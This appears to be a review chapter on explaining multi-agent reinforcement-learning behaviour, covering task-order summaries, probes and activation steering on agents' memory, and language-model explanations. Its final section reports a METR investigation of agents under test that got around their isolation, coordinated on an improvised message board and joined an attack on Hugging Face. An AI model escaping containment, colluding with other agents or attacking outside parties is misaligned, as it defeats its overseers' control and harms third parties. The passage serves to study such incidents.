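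Checking a feasible proposal took between 0.8 and 24 seconds in four kinds of environment. Infeasible proposals took longer, up to about two minutes for a team of nine.

### Robots without a common clock

In their 2026 AAAI artificial intelligence conference paper on decentralised teams, Boggess and colleagues no longer assume a joint policy or records that can be aligned by time. They do assume that when several robots complete a task together, they all finish at the same moment.

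The summary is a *Hasse diagram*, which shows a partial order, where some pairs of items may have no order. Each node is a task with the names of the robots that did it. An arrow means one task came before another. The algorithm has four steps.

1. List the tasks in each robot's record in the order in which it completed them.
2. Go through the lists one robot at a time. Create a node for each new task. If the task already has a node, add the robot's name to it.
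3. Draw an arrow from each task to the robot's next one, and from a starting node to its first.
4. Delete every arrow that a longer path already implies.

The rubble task could also include a fire that robot 1 can put out alone at any time. In this example, the trained robot 1 always lifts the rubble before fighting the fire.

| Record | What the algorithm adds |
|---|---|
| Robot 1: rubble, fire | Start → rubble (robot 1) → fire (robot 1) |
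| Robot 2: rubble | Robot 2's name at the rubble node |
| Robot 3: victim | Start → victim (robot 3) |

The finished diagram has four nodes and two branches. One branch goes from the start to the rubble and then to the fire, and the other goes from the start to the victim. There are no arrows to delete.

The diagram uses shared tasks, rather than a clock, to order events across robots. If robot 2 had opened a door on its way to the pile, the diagram would put the door before the rubble and the rubble before the fire. This would place the door before the fire, even though neither robot's record contains both. Three separate summaries would not show that order.

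### A habit with an arrow and a dependency without one

The diagram puts the fire after the rubble only because robot 1 tends to do the tasks in that order, though it could have put out the fire first. The diagram has no arrow between the rubble and the victim, even though robot 3 can't treat the victim until the others have cleared the rubble. The arrow is missing because no robot did both tasks and no shared task connects them.

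Boggess and colleagues prove that their algorithm always produces a diagram that is "correct" and "complete". A diagram is *correct* if, on every path through it, each robot's tasks appear in the same order as in that robot's record. It is *complete* if, for every robot, some path contains that robot's whole list of tasks.

The rescue team's diagram passes both tests. The path through the rubble and the fire has robot 1's tasks in the recorded order and includes robot 2's only task. The other path includes robot 3's only task. The theorem guarantees that the diagram agrees with each robot's record of that episode, but not that tasks joined by an arrow have to be done in that order, or that tasks with no arrow between them are independent.

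In the 2023 paper, "correct" and "complete" have different meanings. An explanation is correct if it identifies the cause of at least one failure in the user's proposal, and complete if it covers all the failures. The theorem about the diagrams doesn't use these meanings, and it proves far less than they would imply.

An inspector can change the situation to test whether the robots' order of tasks is a habit or whether one task depends on another. Taking control of robot 1 and making it fight the fire first shows whether the task allows the other order. Starting robot 1 next to the fire and letting it act for itself tests whether the policy would ever choose that order. A simulator usually has a clock, even if the robots don't, so the inspector can also log when each task happened. If the victim task always comes after the rubble task, the inspector can keep robot 2 away from the pile and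 see whether robot 3 ever succeeds with the victim.

### "Must" and "may"

The same problem affects the answers to users' questions. To answer a "when" query, the program collects diagrams from many episodes and finds the node for the queried task. Any task with a path to or from that node has a known order relative to it. All other tasks go into what Boggess and colleagues call an *uncertainty dictionary*. The program then looks for the shortest condition, as in the 2022 method. The template uses "must" for conditions with a known order and "may" for uncertain ones.

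In the paper's example, agents 2 and 4 do task C together. The answer is that agents 2 and 4 must each complete C, which only repeats the question, and that task A must be complete and task B may need to be.

If a user asks when robot 1 fights the fire, an answer in this form would say that the team must have cleared the rubble, but the task doesn't require that. If the user asks when robot 3 treats the victim, the answer would say that clearing the rubble and putting out the fire may each be necessary. The user can't tell from this that the first is essential and the second is irrelevant.

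"Why not" and "what" queries use the same dictionary. The program lists a task as certain if it comes next after the given task in some diagram, and as possible if their order isn't known. Marking this uncertainty is still better than ignoring it. But it is a mistake to read "must" as a claim about what the task requires, because the evidence shows only that the robots did things in that order.

### Eight nodes against 534

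Boggess and colleagues compared their diagrams with a method for single agents, which draws one abstract policy graph for each robot and places the graphs side by side. They ran 100 episodes in each of four environments, with up to nine robots and 19 tasks.

| Environment | Robots, tasks | Nodes in a Hasse diagram | Nodes in the separate graphs | Conditions in a "when" answer, new method | Conditions in a "when" answer, older method |
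|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9, 7 | 8 | 534 | 9 certain, 2 uncertain | 54 certain |
| Foraging | 9, 9 | 10 | 723 | 13 certain, 11 uncertain | 104 certain |
| Warehouse | 4, 19 | 20 | 1,274 | 0 certain, 153 uncertain | 267 certain |
| Pressure plates | 7, 6 | 7 | 265 | 8 certain, 3 uncertain | 20 certain |

The comparison of 8 nodes with 534 is unfair, because a Hasse diagram shows one episode, while the separate graphs pool all 100. In search and rescue, every episode produced a different diagram, so printing them all would take 800 nodes, more than the older method's 534. The diagram's size also doesn't measure how simple the team's behaviour is. In all four environments, it has one node for each task plus the starting node, because of how the algorithm works.

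Boggess and colleagues suggest summarising many episodes with a representative diagram, such as the most frequent one. In the search-and-rescue setting, each of the 100 diagrams occurred only once, so there was no most frequent one. They point out that these diagrams had only six different numbers of arrows. But diagrams with the same number of arrows can put the tasks in quite different orders.

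The warehouse result shows where the method stops being useful. Its diagrams have 20 nodes and 19 arrows, as separate chains of tasks would, with hardly any shared tasks to connect them. The diagrams therefore give almost no information about the order of different robots' tasks, and the answer to a "when" query is a list of 153 conditions that may be necessary, which no operator could use. The older method's answer is still worse, because it doesn't represent uncertainty about order and presents 267 conditions as certain.

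### What the participants could answer

Boggess and colleagues tested each method by having people answer questions about the robots and then rate the explanations on understanding, satisfaction, detail, completeness, usefulness for answering the questions, and what they conveyed about the robots' reliability and trustworthiness.

| Explanation | People | Alternative | Average correct answers | Significantly higher ratings |
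|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team chart, 2022 | 116 | Animation of the same path | 1.8 against 0.9 of 2 | Completeness |
| Filtered answers, 2022 | 116 | Unfiltered answers | 5.2 against 2.3 of 6 | All seven |
| Explanation of a failed plan, 2023 | 88 | A single-agent method adapted to teams | 3.1 against 0.6 of 4 | Four of seven |
| Summary for decentralised teams | 20 | Separate graph for each robot | 4.25 against 3.1 of 6 | Completeness |
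| Answers for decentralised teams | 21 | Merged answers for single robots | More for all three types of query | All seven |

The gains in correct answers are large, but the comparisons were often set up in the new method's favour. In the 2023 study, the alternative explanation covered only the first failure, and Boggess and colleagues acknowledge that people couldn't answer their example question correctly without an explanation of the second. If all four questions had the same choices as that example ("yes", "no" and "not sure"), random guessing would give 1.3 correct answers on average, which is more than people with the alternative explanation got. They may have chosen "not sure", or the missing reason may have misled them.

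The statistics for 2022 also overstate how certain the results are. The tests seem to count every answer as a separate observation, although each person gave several. The differences are so large that an analysis that accounted for this would probably reach the same conclusion.

None of the 20 people in the study saw a Hasse diagram. They got a table of who does what and a list of rules such as "task 1 before task 2", while the alternative was a set of flowcharts. The improvement of 1.15 correct answers could therefore come partly from the format. Participants learned their scores before rating the summaries, but only one of the seven ratings, completeness, was significantly higher, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

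The study with 21 people tested the "must" and "may" answers. Participants had to predict, for example, which tasks could follow a given one, and the alternative explanation never listed the uncertain tasks. The study is good evidence that people can understand and use information about uncertainty, and the information didn't slow them down.

Some questions in the summary study asked whether one task must always come before another. For the rescue team, someone who relied on the rules would answer that the rubble must come before the fire. If answers were scored against the summaries, this one would be marked correct, even though the order is robot 1's habit and the task doesn't require it.

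## Finding out what agents believe

A summary of the rescue team's tasks can show that robot 3 treats the victim after the others clear the rubble, but not whether robot 3's network keeps track of the rubble while the robot waits at the corner, where it can't see the rubble. An agent's *belief* is whatever its internal state carries about things it can't currently observe, including the other agents. An inspector can infer beliefs from behaviour or read them from the network's activations. Developers who still control training can also build them into the network as named variables.

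### An exact belief and a network's memory

For a program with a full model of the environment, a belief has an exact form, a probability distribution over the hidden facts. Suppose the only hidden fact is whether the pile is clear, and at step nine the probability of that is 0.4. Robot 3 then meets robot 1. If the pile is clear, such a meeting has a probability of 0.6, because robot 1 leaves after lifting. If the pile is blocked, the probability is only 0.1. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

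$$P(\text{clear}\mid\text{meeting}) = \frac{0.6\times 0.4}{0.6\times 0.4 + 0.1\times 0.6} = \frac{0.24}{0.30} = 0.8.$$

The absence of a meeting is evidence too. It would lower the probability to $0.16/0.70$, or about 0.23. The calculation must also allow for changes between observations. If the other robots have a 10 per cent chance of clearing a blocked pile during the next step, 0.23 rises to about 0.31 before robot 3 observes anything new. In general,

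$$b'(s') \propto P(o\mid s')\sum_s P(s'\mid s)\,b(s),$$

where $b$ is the old belief, $s$ and $s'$ are the hidden situations before and after the step, and $o$ is the new observation. These probabilities depend on the other robots' policies. If robot 1 wandered about at random, a meeting might be equally likely in both cases, and the belief would stay at 0.4.

A recurrent network (one with memory) doesn't have to calculate any of this. Training on reward changes the memory only in ways that tend to improve the actions. Robot 3's memory might hold something close to the exact probability, or just a record of whether it has met robot 1, or a count of steps. It may also represent different probabilities the same way. If waiting is best whenever the probability is below 0.7, robot 3 doesn't need to distinguish 0.2 from 0.5, unless the difference affects a later choice.

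### Changing the world out of sight

Psychologists use the Sally-Anne test to find out whether children understand false beliefs. Sally leaves an object in one place, someone moves it while she is away, and the child has to predict where she will look for it. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built a version for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Each agent saw only the 5-by-5 area around it in an 11-by-11 grid. It had to reach a subgoal and then collect its preferred object. Stepping on the subgoal sometimes made the objects swap places.

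In the test, the agent saw its preferred object and then walked away to the subgoal. The agent became much less likely to turn back towards the object's old position if the swap happened in view, but a swap out of view didn't change that probability.

That second result was inevitable. A network with the same inputs and the same memory produces the same output, so no agent could have responded at once to a swap it didn't see. The agent's turn back towards a place outside its current view is better evidence of a false belief, because it suggests that its memory still held the object's position.

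Testing robot 3 by clearing the blocked pile out of sight, after it has seen the pile and reached the corner, has the same weakness. Robot 3 will keep waiting at first whether it has a belief about the pile or just a timer. A more informative test compares two episodes in which robot 3 has the same view at the corner at the same step but a different history. In one it passed a blocked pile on the way, and in the other a cleared one. If it waits only in the first, its memory must contain something that depends on what it saw. If it waits in both, it may have forgotten the pile, or it may remember the pile without using that memory here.

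Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained an observer network to predict what agents would do. The observer was given recordings of an agent's past episodes and the current episode so far. It had access to the whole map, including swaps that the agent couldn't see. After training on 40 agents, it predicted that 40 new agents would mostly stay on course after a swap out of their sight. It made similar predictions even when its training recordings contained no swaps. But it predicted small reactions to some distant swaps that the agents couldn't have noticed.

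To get explicit beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues gave the agents an extra output and trained it to report where each object was. The observer then learned to predict these reports from behaviour. Rabinowitz and colleagues note that the reported beliefs don't cause the agents' actions, because the reports and the actions are separate outputs of the same memory. The extra training also made the memory more likely to hold the objects' positions, so the reports can't show that agents trained on reward alone would hold those positions in memory.

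### Telling a belief from a preference

Someone who stops going to a café may believe it has closed or may have lost interest in it. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, using simulated pedestrians that followed hand-written rules rather than learning from reward. The pedestrians could visit 24 places in six categories. All the places were open, but some pedestrians falsely believed that up to five were closed.

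The observer network estimated a pedestrian's preferences from ten past walks. It estimated beliefs by comparing those walks with five recent ones, since suddenly avoiding a favourite place suggests that the pedestrian believes it is closed. It then predicted the destination from both estimates and the current path. Training used the pedestrians' true beliefs and preferences as labels, and nobody has such labels for robot 3.

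The network got 76.1 per cent of the beliefs right, but answering "open" every time would get at least 79 per cent right. Doering and colleagues consider the F1 score for false beliefs more informative. It combines the share of reported false beliefs that the pedestrian actually holds with the share of the pedestrian's false beliefs that the network reports. The network scored 33.3 per cent, compared with zero for always answering "open". But always answering "closed" would score 34 per cent for a pedestrian with five false beliefs and 22 per cent for one with three, so the result is weak evidence that the network can recognise false beliefs.

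Doering and colleagues also edited the estimates halfway through a walk. Replacing the estimated preferences with a hand-made preference for another category raised the predicted probability of that category by about 0.34. Marking the true destination as closed lowered its probability by only 0.015 for familiar pedestrians and 0.024 for new ones. A version of the network without beliefs predicted destinations about as well, to within one percentage point. In this setting, movements revealed much more about preferences than about beliefs. The edits changed only the observer's predictions, so they don't show what controls an agent.

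An inspector can learn more about an agent by changing its surroundings. Shu, Xiong and colleagues (2018) trained a learner to do this in *Interactive Agent Modeling by Learning to Probe*. In one task, the agent it studied always walked through the same gap in a wall because the layout never changed. The learner could remove a wall block and see the agent use the new gap when it was closer. Across four tasks, models trained this way predicted actions in new settings better than models trained only by watching. The agents in the study followed fixed rules, but the principle also applies to agents with learned policies.

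### Training a probe and checking it

A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples. For robot 3, the inspector records its memory at the corner over many episodes and labels each record "clear" or "blocked" according to the true state of the pile. A linear probe calculates a score for each label $k$,

$$\ell_k = w_k\cdot g,$$

where $g$ is the list of numbers in the memory and $w_k$ is a list of weights. It chooses the label with the higher score. Training adjusts the probe's weights and leaves robot 3's network unchanged. The test should use whole episodes that the training left out, because records from neighbouring steps are nearly identical.

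A probe can score well for uninteresting reasons, so it needs controls.

| Why the probe might score well | Control |
|---|---|
| One label is almost always correct | Score each label separately, for example with F1 |
| The current view reveals the answer | Train the same probe on the raw observation |
| The pile is usually clear late in the episode | Train a probe on the step number alone |
| The probe does the calculation itself | Use a small probe, and train it on an untrained network or with shuffled labels for comparison |

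In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) took several of these precautions when probing an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get them permanently stuck. For every square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would step onto it, and from where. The smallest probes had 160 weights and used the 32 memory values for a single square. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others.

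The probes did far better on the agent's memory than on raw observations. Including the neighbouring squares greatly improved the observation probes but hardly helped the memory probes. This suggests that the network stores its prediction for each square in the matching part of its memory.

Sokoban shows the player the whole board, so these probes reveal a plan, not a belief about something hidden. For robot 3, the raw observation isn't a strong enough control because the memory also draws on earlier observations. The inspector should train another probe on a few simple facts from the robot's history, such as whether it has met robot 1. If that probe does as well as the one trained on the memory, the memory may hold only a record of the meeting and nothing more specific about the pile.

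Labelling the pile "clear" or "blocked" doesn't test whether the memory distinguishes a probability of 0.8 from one of 0.95. An inspector with a model of the task could instead train the probe to predict the exact belief. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) used probes on a poker-playing network to look for a similar quantity, a hand's equity, which is roughly its expected share of the pot. Overall, two-layer probes were more accurate than linear ones. A larger probe can find information that the network stores in a more complicated form, but it may also calculate the answer from simpler information, such as which cards the player holds.

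In the best-known probing study of a learned team, Jaderberg and colleagues (2019) at DeepMind examined agents trained to play Capture the Flag, a video game in which two teams try to take each other's flags. They tested whether simple classifiers could read 200 yes-or-no facts, such as whether an agent had recently seen its teammate, from the agent's internal state. They said an agent knew a fact if the classifier could read it accurately. This is a reasonable test of what information is available to the agent, but it doesn't show which facts affected its actions.

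In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020) show how large the gap can be between having information and acting on it correctly. They trained four types of agent to take food only when another animal couldn't see it. In three of the four types, a linear probe could reliably read whether the other animal saw the food, but only one type learned to do the task well.

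### Changing what the probe reads

To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, the inspector can change it inside the network and watch what happens, a method called *activation steering*. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, make the smallest change that raises a probe's score to a chosen level $\alpha$. For activations $h$ and probe weights $p$, the new activations are

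$$h' = h + \frac{\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p)}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,p.$$

Suppose robot 3's memory has only two numbers, $h = (1, 0.5)$, and the weights for "clear" are $p = (3, 4)$. The score is $3 + 2 = 5$. Adding $p$ to the memory raises the score by $\lVert p\rVert^2 = 25$, so the inspector adds it once to reach a score of 30. The memory becomes $(4, 4.5)$. If robot 3 now steps forward at a corner where it would otherwise have waited, the edited information can affect its choice.

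The Sokoban results show that some readable information has little effect when edited.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4% | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3% | 7.1% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2% | 5.5% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% |

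The probe for the next box was slightly more accurate than the one for the agent's direction, but neither gave much control over the agent. Only the probe for box directions had a strong effect. It also predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. Many of its failed edits would have made the agent push a box into a dead end. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the success rate rose to 82.5 per cent.

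A failed edit doesn't prove that the network ignores the information. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the memory for only one square, so the rest of the memory could still contain the old plan. Strong edits also sometimes made the agent act at random. An inspector might change "the pile is clear" in robot 3's network but leave a separate trace that it has never met robot 1, which could keep it waiting.

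Bush and colleagues also steered their agent by editing its plan, on simpler levels. The two groups disagree about how the network makes the plan. Bush and colleagues think it resembles a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network scores whole plans and picks the best, though they say they have low confidence in this conclusion. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reads the plan directly from individual parts of the memory, without probes, so the plan is less likely to be an artifact of the probes. The paper also describes part of the process that builds the plan.

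Robot 3 may be using its eight steps at the corner to compute, as the Sokoban agent seems to do when it walks in circles. That agent sometimes circles before making a push that it can't undo, and its plan changes 60 per cent faster then than at other times. Forcing it to stand still for six steps at the start of a level also raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent, so it apparently gains from extra computation even when nothing on the board has changed. To test this explanation for robot 3, the inspector could hold it still for eight steps before it reaches the corner, without giving it any news of the pile. If it then hardly waits at the corner, it may have needed the computing time, although a simple step counter would produce the same result. Checking whether its activations keep changing during the delay could help distinguish the two explanations.

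Beliefs about other players are harder to test this way. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) edited language models' internal beliefs about an opponent's strategy in repeated games, then compared their choices with the ones they made when the opponent really had the strategy they had been edited to believe in. The edit moved the choices closer to those in about 70 per cent of trials. The study calls the influence weak, which seems fair, since random changes would sometimes do the same.

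Comparison with a real case is a good standard for robot 3 too. After we edit its belief to "the pile is clear", the robot should act as it does after actually seeing a cleared pile. If it leaves the corner and then wanders off, the edit may only have disrupted its network.

Causal evidence of this kind is scarce for teams trained by reward. Poupart and colleagues call interpretability "anecdotal" in multi-agent deep reinforcement learning, and suggest steering agents to make them more cooperative or to divide goals among them. Inspectors could use the method from the Sokoban studies on a team, but those studies are not evidence that team members form similar plans about one another.

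### Beliefs as named variables

Developers can make probes unnecessary by giving the network a labelled output for each belief. In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) divide part of each agent's network in two. One part outputs named beliefs $b$, such as which landmark is the target, and learns by comparing them with the truth. The other outputs a *residual* $z$, a compressed version of whatever else the agent might need. The actor uses both $b$ and $z$ to choose actions.

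The actor could ignore the named beliefs if the residual contained the same information. The training therefore tries to reduce their *mutual information*,

$$I(B;Z)=\sum_{b,z}p(b,z)\log\frac{p(b,z)}{p(b)\,p(z)},$$

which is zero only when the beliefs and the residual are statistically independent. Oguntola and colleagues can't calculate this exactly, so they use another network to estimate an upper bound and minimise that. A low estimate is reassuring but doesn't guarantee independence.

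Full independence may not be desirable. Robot 3 needs to know where robot 1 is to avoid bumping into it, but robot 1's position is also evidence about the pile. If the residual includes that position, the actor can infer something about the pile without the named variable. Training the residual to exclude the position may make robot 3 move less safely.

A named variable can also carry information beyond what it is named for. The value for "the pile is clear" will probably rise over an episode, because the pile is more often clear at later steps, so the actor could use it to estimate how much time has passed. Training the variable on reward could make this worse by leading it to encode anything useful to the actor. Oguntola and colleagues prevent that by training the belief part only against the truth, but the actor can still use any correlations that remain.

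A named variable is easier to test than a probe. The inspector can set "the pile is clear" to 0 and then to 1, keeping the residual fixed, and see whether robot 3's action changes. If a change as small as 0.10 to 0.15 makes robot 3 turn left instead of right, the actor may be using the number for something other than the pile.

### Beliefs about what others believe

A *second-order belief* is a belief about another agent's belief. Suppose robot 1 knows that the pile is clear and that robot 3 hasn't seen the pile. Robot 1 might go past the corner so that robot 3 sees it coming. If robot 1 makes this detour only when robot 3 doesn't know the pile is clear, that would suggest a second-order belief. If it always goes past the corner, a fixed route is enough to explain the behaviour.

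The card game Hanabi seems to demand such reasoning. Players cooperate to play cards in the right order, but each sees everyone's cards except their own and has to rely on a limited number of hints. Suppose a player knows from a hint that two of their cards are red, and the red cards still unaccounted for are two 3s, two 4s and a 5. The probability that the first card is a 3 and the second a 4 is $\frac{2}{5}\times\frac{2}{4}=0.2$.

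In *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi* (2021), Fuchs, Chadwick and colleagues gave their agents probabilities of this kind as inputs. To save time, they treated the cards as independent, which would give 0.16 in the example. Some agents also received an estimate of what their partners believed. To make it, the program assumed that the agent held its own most likely hand, then calculated the probabilities from what the partner would see. The training also rewarded hints that brought a partner's estimated belief closer to the partner's real cards.

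| Agent | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, the standard method | 20.6 | 18.7 | 18.0 | 15.3 |
| With beliefs about its own hand | 21.6 | 19.8 | 17.4 | 18.9 |
| With partners' beliefs as well | 21.4 | 19.8 | 19.1 | 18.5 |

These are average scores over 1,000 games, out of a possible 25. Information about partners' beliefs clearly improved scores only in four-player games. Fuchs and colleagues also found that, without the reward for hints, this information brought no improvement over Rainbow. The agents may therefore have learned to give useful hints without relying much on the second-order beliefs in their inputs. An inspector could test this by changing only those inputs during a game and checking whether the agent gives a different hint.

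Oguntola and colleagues rewarded agents for predicting other agents' beliefs. They used a variant of physical deception, the game from the MAVIPER tests, in which two cooperating agents hide a target from an adversary. With named beliefs but no prediction reward, the cooperating agents earned 2.21 on average and the adversary −15.17. When the cooperating agents also got the prediction reward, they earned 2.76 and the adversary −17.78. When only the adversary got the prediction reward, it earned −14.01 and the cooperating agents 1.64.

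The reward clearly changed how the agents played, at least in this one simple game and over five training runs, but this doesn't show that they used second-order beliefs when choosing actions. The reward is higher when other agents' beliefs are easy to predict, so the agents may have learned to seek out situations where they could watch the others. According to Oguntola and colleagues' description of the network, the actor receives the agent's own beliefs and the residual, but not its predictions about other agents.

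### When a simpler cue is enough

Labash and colleagues took their task from experiments with chimpanzees. A subordinate agent gained 1,000 points for eating food that a dominant agent couldn't see and lost 1,000 for eating food that the dominant agent could see. Only the subordinate learned. The best type of agent took 93.4 per cent of the unseen food and avoided 99.3 per cent of the seen food.

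The subordinate didn't need to represent what the dominant knew. The dominant could see everything in the half of the grid it faced, and there were no obstacles, so the subordinate only had to check whether the food was in front of the dominant. Labash and colleagues call this skill "level 0" perspective taking, because their agents needed long training on this one task, whereas children and chimpanzees can do such tasks without such training. Putting a wall between the dominant and the food would be a harder test. An agent that tracks only which way the dominant faces would still avoid the food, even though the dominant couldn't see it. But an agent that had never encountered walls might also avoid the food because the situation was new, so it should first learn about walls in a different task.

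For robot 3, three explanations of the waiting lead to different predictions.

| Test | Robot 3 counts steps | Meeting robot 1 triggers a move | Robot 3 tracks whether the pile is clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 comes past at step 15 instead of step 9 | It leaves at step 9 | It leaves at step 15 | It leaves at step 15 |
| Robot 1 comes past early, and robot 3 has just seen that the pile is still blocked | It leaves at step 9 | It leaves early | It keeps waiting |
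| Robot 3 sees the cleared pile on its way to the corner and never meets robot 1 | It leaves at step 9 | It keeps waiting | It hardly waits |

The last two tests are the most useful because they separate the pile from the event that usually signals it. An agent with a belief about the pile should respond to any good evidence of it, while an agent with a trigger responds only to one cue. Real policies may fall in between, for example by using two cues and ignoring a third.

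Messages between agents allow the same kind of test. Suppose the team develops a code in training, and robot 1 nearly always sends signal 4 after clearing the pile. The signal then carries information about the pile, but robot 3 may treat it only as an instruction to move. To find out, the inspector can send signal 4 in situations where a clear pile calls for different actions. Robot 3 should walk to the victim if it is at the corner, choose the route past the pile if it is in another room with two routes, and do nothing if it has already treated the victim. If it steps forward every time, it has learned a command. If it acts appropriately in all three situations, even when the signal came several steps earlier, that is good evidence that its memory carries a belief about the pile.

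## Explanations in words from language models

A language model can describe a recording of robot 3 in a sentence such as "it waits at the corner until the others have cleared the pile", but its only information about robot 3 is what its prompt contains. A language model can also be the agent itself, and many such agents write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning comes from the same network that chooses the actions, and can affect what that network does next.

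### From a decision path to a sentence

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* presents a method that explains one action at a time:

1. Fit a decision tree to the agent's behaviour with DAGGER, the imitation method that VIPER builds on. Each agent needs this only once.
2. For the action in question, extract the *decision path*, the series of tests that leads through the tree to that action.
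3. Put the path into a prompt as text, with a description of the task, a note on what such a path means and a few worked examples. A language model then writes the explanation.

The language model's sentence can go beyond the rules, unlike the template answers that Boggess and colleagues use. In the search-and-rescue task, an agent with a *search* strategy explores every room before dealing with any rubble, while one with a *rescue* strategy deals with rubble and victims as it finds them. When a searching engineer walks past visible rubble, its path through the tree tests only which rooms are unexplored. The language model can infer that the engineer is ignoring the rubble for now. But if the tree leaves out an input that the network uses, as signal B1's tree may have done, the language model will describe that omission as the agent's choice.

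The most revealing test used situations where both strategies lead to the same action now but different actions at the next step. A human expert graded 20 of GPT-4's explanations for each combination of strategy and prompt. GPT-4 also predicted the next action from its own explanation.

| What the prompt said about the agent's behaviour | Searching agents: strategy correct | Searching agents: next action correct | Rescuing agents: strategy correct | Rescuing agents: next action correct |
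|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision path | 90% | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| Recorded situations and actions | 0% | 5% | 60% | 80% |
| Nothing | 0% | 30% | 70% | 80% |

Without a path, GPT-4 tended to describe every agent as a rescuer, so it was often right about rescuers but never about searchers. Adding recordings didn't help. Similarly, when agents walked a fixed route and ignored both rubble and victims, GPT-4 recognised this in 80 per cent of cases with the path and hardly ever without it.

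A narrator given the task and a recording of robot 3 could make the same kind of mistake. It might say the robot is waiting for the others, because a sensible rescuer would wait, when the robot is only counting to eight.

GPT-4 still made mistakes when given the path. When searching agents were on their way to a goal, it named the right strategy in 90 per cent of cases but the right goal in only 25 per cent. When rescuing agents were about to complete a goal, it predicted the next action correctly in 40 per cent of cases with the path, compared with 75 per cent with recordings and 65 per cent with neither. A path covers only the current action, so it contains little about what comes next.

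The conditions were also favourable because the researchers programmed the agents' strategies by hand. They could therefore compare the explanations with known intentions, and a tree can capture tidy strategies like these quite easily.

### Explanations that people liked and that misled them

The same paper reports a study with 29 university students. They watched part of an episode, predicted the agent's next move, read an explanation and predicted again. Their odds of being right were about 14 times as high with an explanation based on the path as with one based on recordings, and 4 times as high as with no explanation. The paper doesn't directly compare explanations based on recordings with no explanation, but these two figures suggest that reading them made people's predictions worse.

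Yet when the students compared the two kinds, they showed no significant preference for the better one. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but still liked it because it could have been true of another agent. They were judging whether the explanation was plausible, and language models are very good at writing plausible sentences. The paper lists increased trust as a benefit of explanations in ordinary language, but trust in the explanations based on recordings would have been misplaced.

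Wording does affect understanding. A fourth kind of explanation listed the tests on the path. It contained the same facts about the agent as the language model's prompt, but the students' odds of being right were about 18 times as high with the language model's explanation.

Explanations based on paths also contained far fewer invented details than those based on recordings. Recordings sometimes led to more inventions than an empty prompt, apparently because GPT-4 made more cautious claims when it had no information. The students marked anything that looked false or illogical, but their marks were not significantly related to the actual inventions. The paper concludes that people can't reliably detect inventions. That may be right, but the odds ratio of 1.6 has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.3 to 10, so the data are also consistent with fairly good detection.

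One remedy is to let people ask follow-up questions, which *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023) tried with GPT-4 in a similar search-and-rescue task. The answers can clarify an obscure sentence, but they can't add information about the agent that wasn't in the prompt. An inspector who asks why robot 3 waited may therefore get only a more detailed guess.

### Agents that write down their reasoning

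When the agent is a language model, the inspector can read its *chain of thought*, the text it generates on the way to an answer or action. The largest published attempt to work out from such text why a group of agents acted as it did is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems.

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on an improvised board, and roughly 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning.

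About 95 per cent of these agents were copies of one OpenAI research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Each had its own task to pass, though some tasks were duplicates. They weren't strictly a MARL team like the rescue robots, whose policies developed together under a shared reward. Language-model agents can be trained separately and meet only when they are in use, so they may cooperate without any joint training. METR noticed that agents immediately understood messages that seemed too terse to make sense, and suggests that they had a shared context because they were copies of the same or similar models.

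Training may still have contributed to the cooperation. One researcher said the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases, and OpenAI has described agents using similar boards during training since May. METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how the behaviour arose, so we can't learn from the investigation how much of the cooperation came from training.

A language-model agent carries much of its memory from one step to the next as its own earlier text, which anyone can read, while robot 3's memory is a list of numbers that an inspector has to read with a probe. However, the computation that produces each word is as hidden as robot 3's computation.

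### Displays for a thousand transcripts

Most transcripts were too long to read in full, often many millions of tokens (words or parts of words). The investigators had AI agents build software for navigating them, with notes on key events. The investigators also drew a chart with one line for each agent, coloured to show when it found the board, first wrote on it and first joined the attack. The chart is like the timelines in MARLens, but with hundreds of lines instead of four. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90 per cent soon joined it.

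The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol go through the transcripts in segments and pick out the most important messages that each agent wrote and read. They matched these to find which agents had read whose messages. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored, from 1 to 5, how much reading each message changed what the agent did. This helps find messages worth examining, but the scores are GPT-5.6 Sol's judgements, not measurements made by rerunning the agent without the message.

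The times in the display can also be wrong. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In a test on known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours off. An error that large can put two events in the wrong order and so mislead readers about which agent could have influenced the other.

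### What METR inferred about motives

GPT-5.6 Sol also tagged the reasons it found in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several tags.

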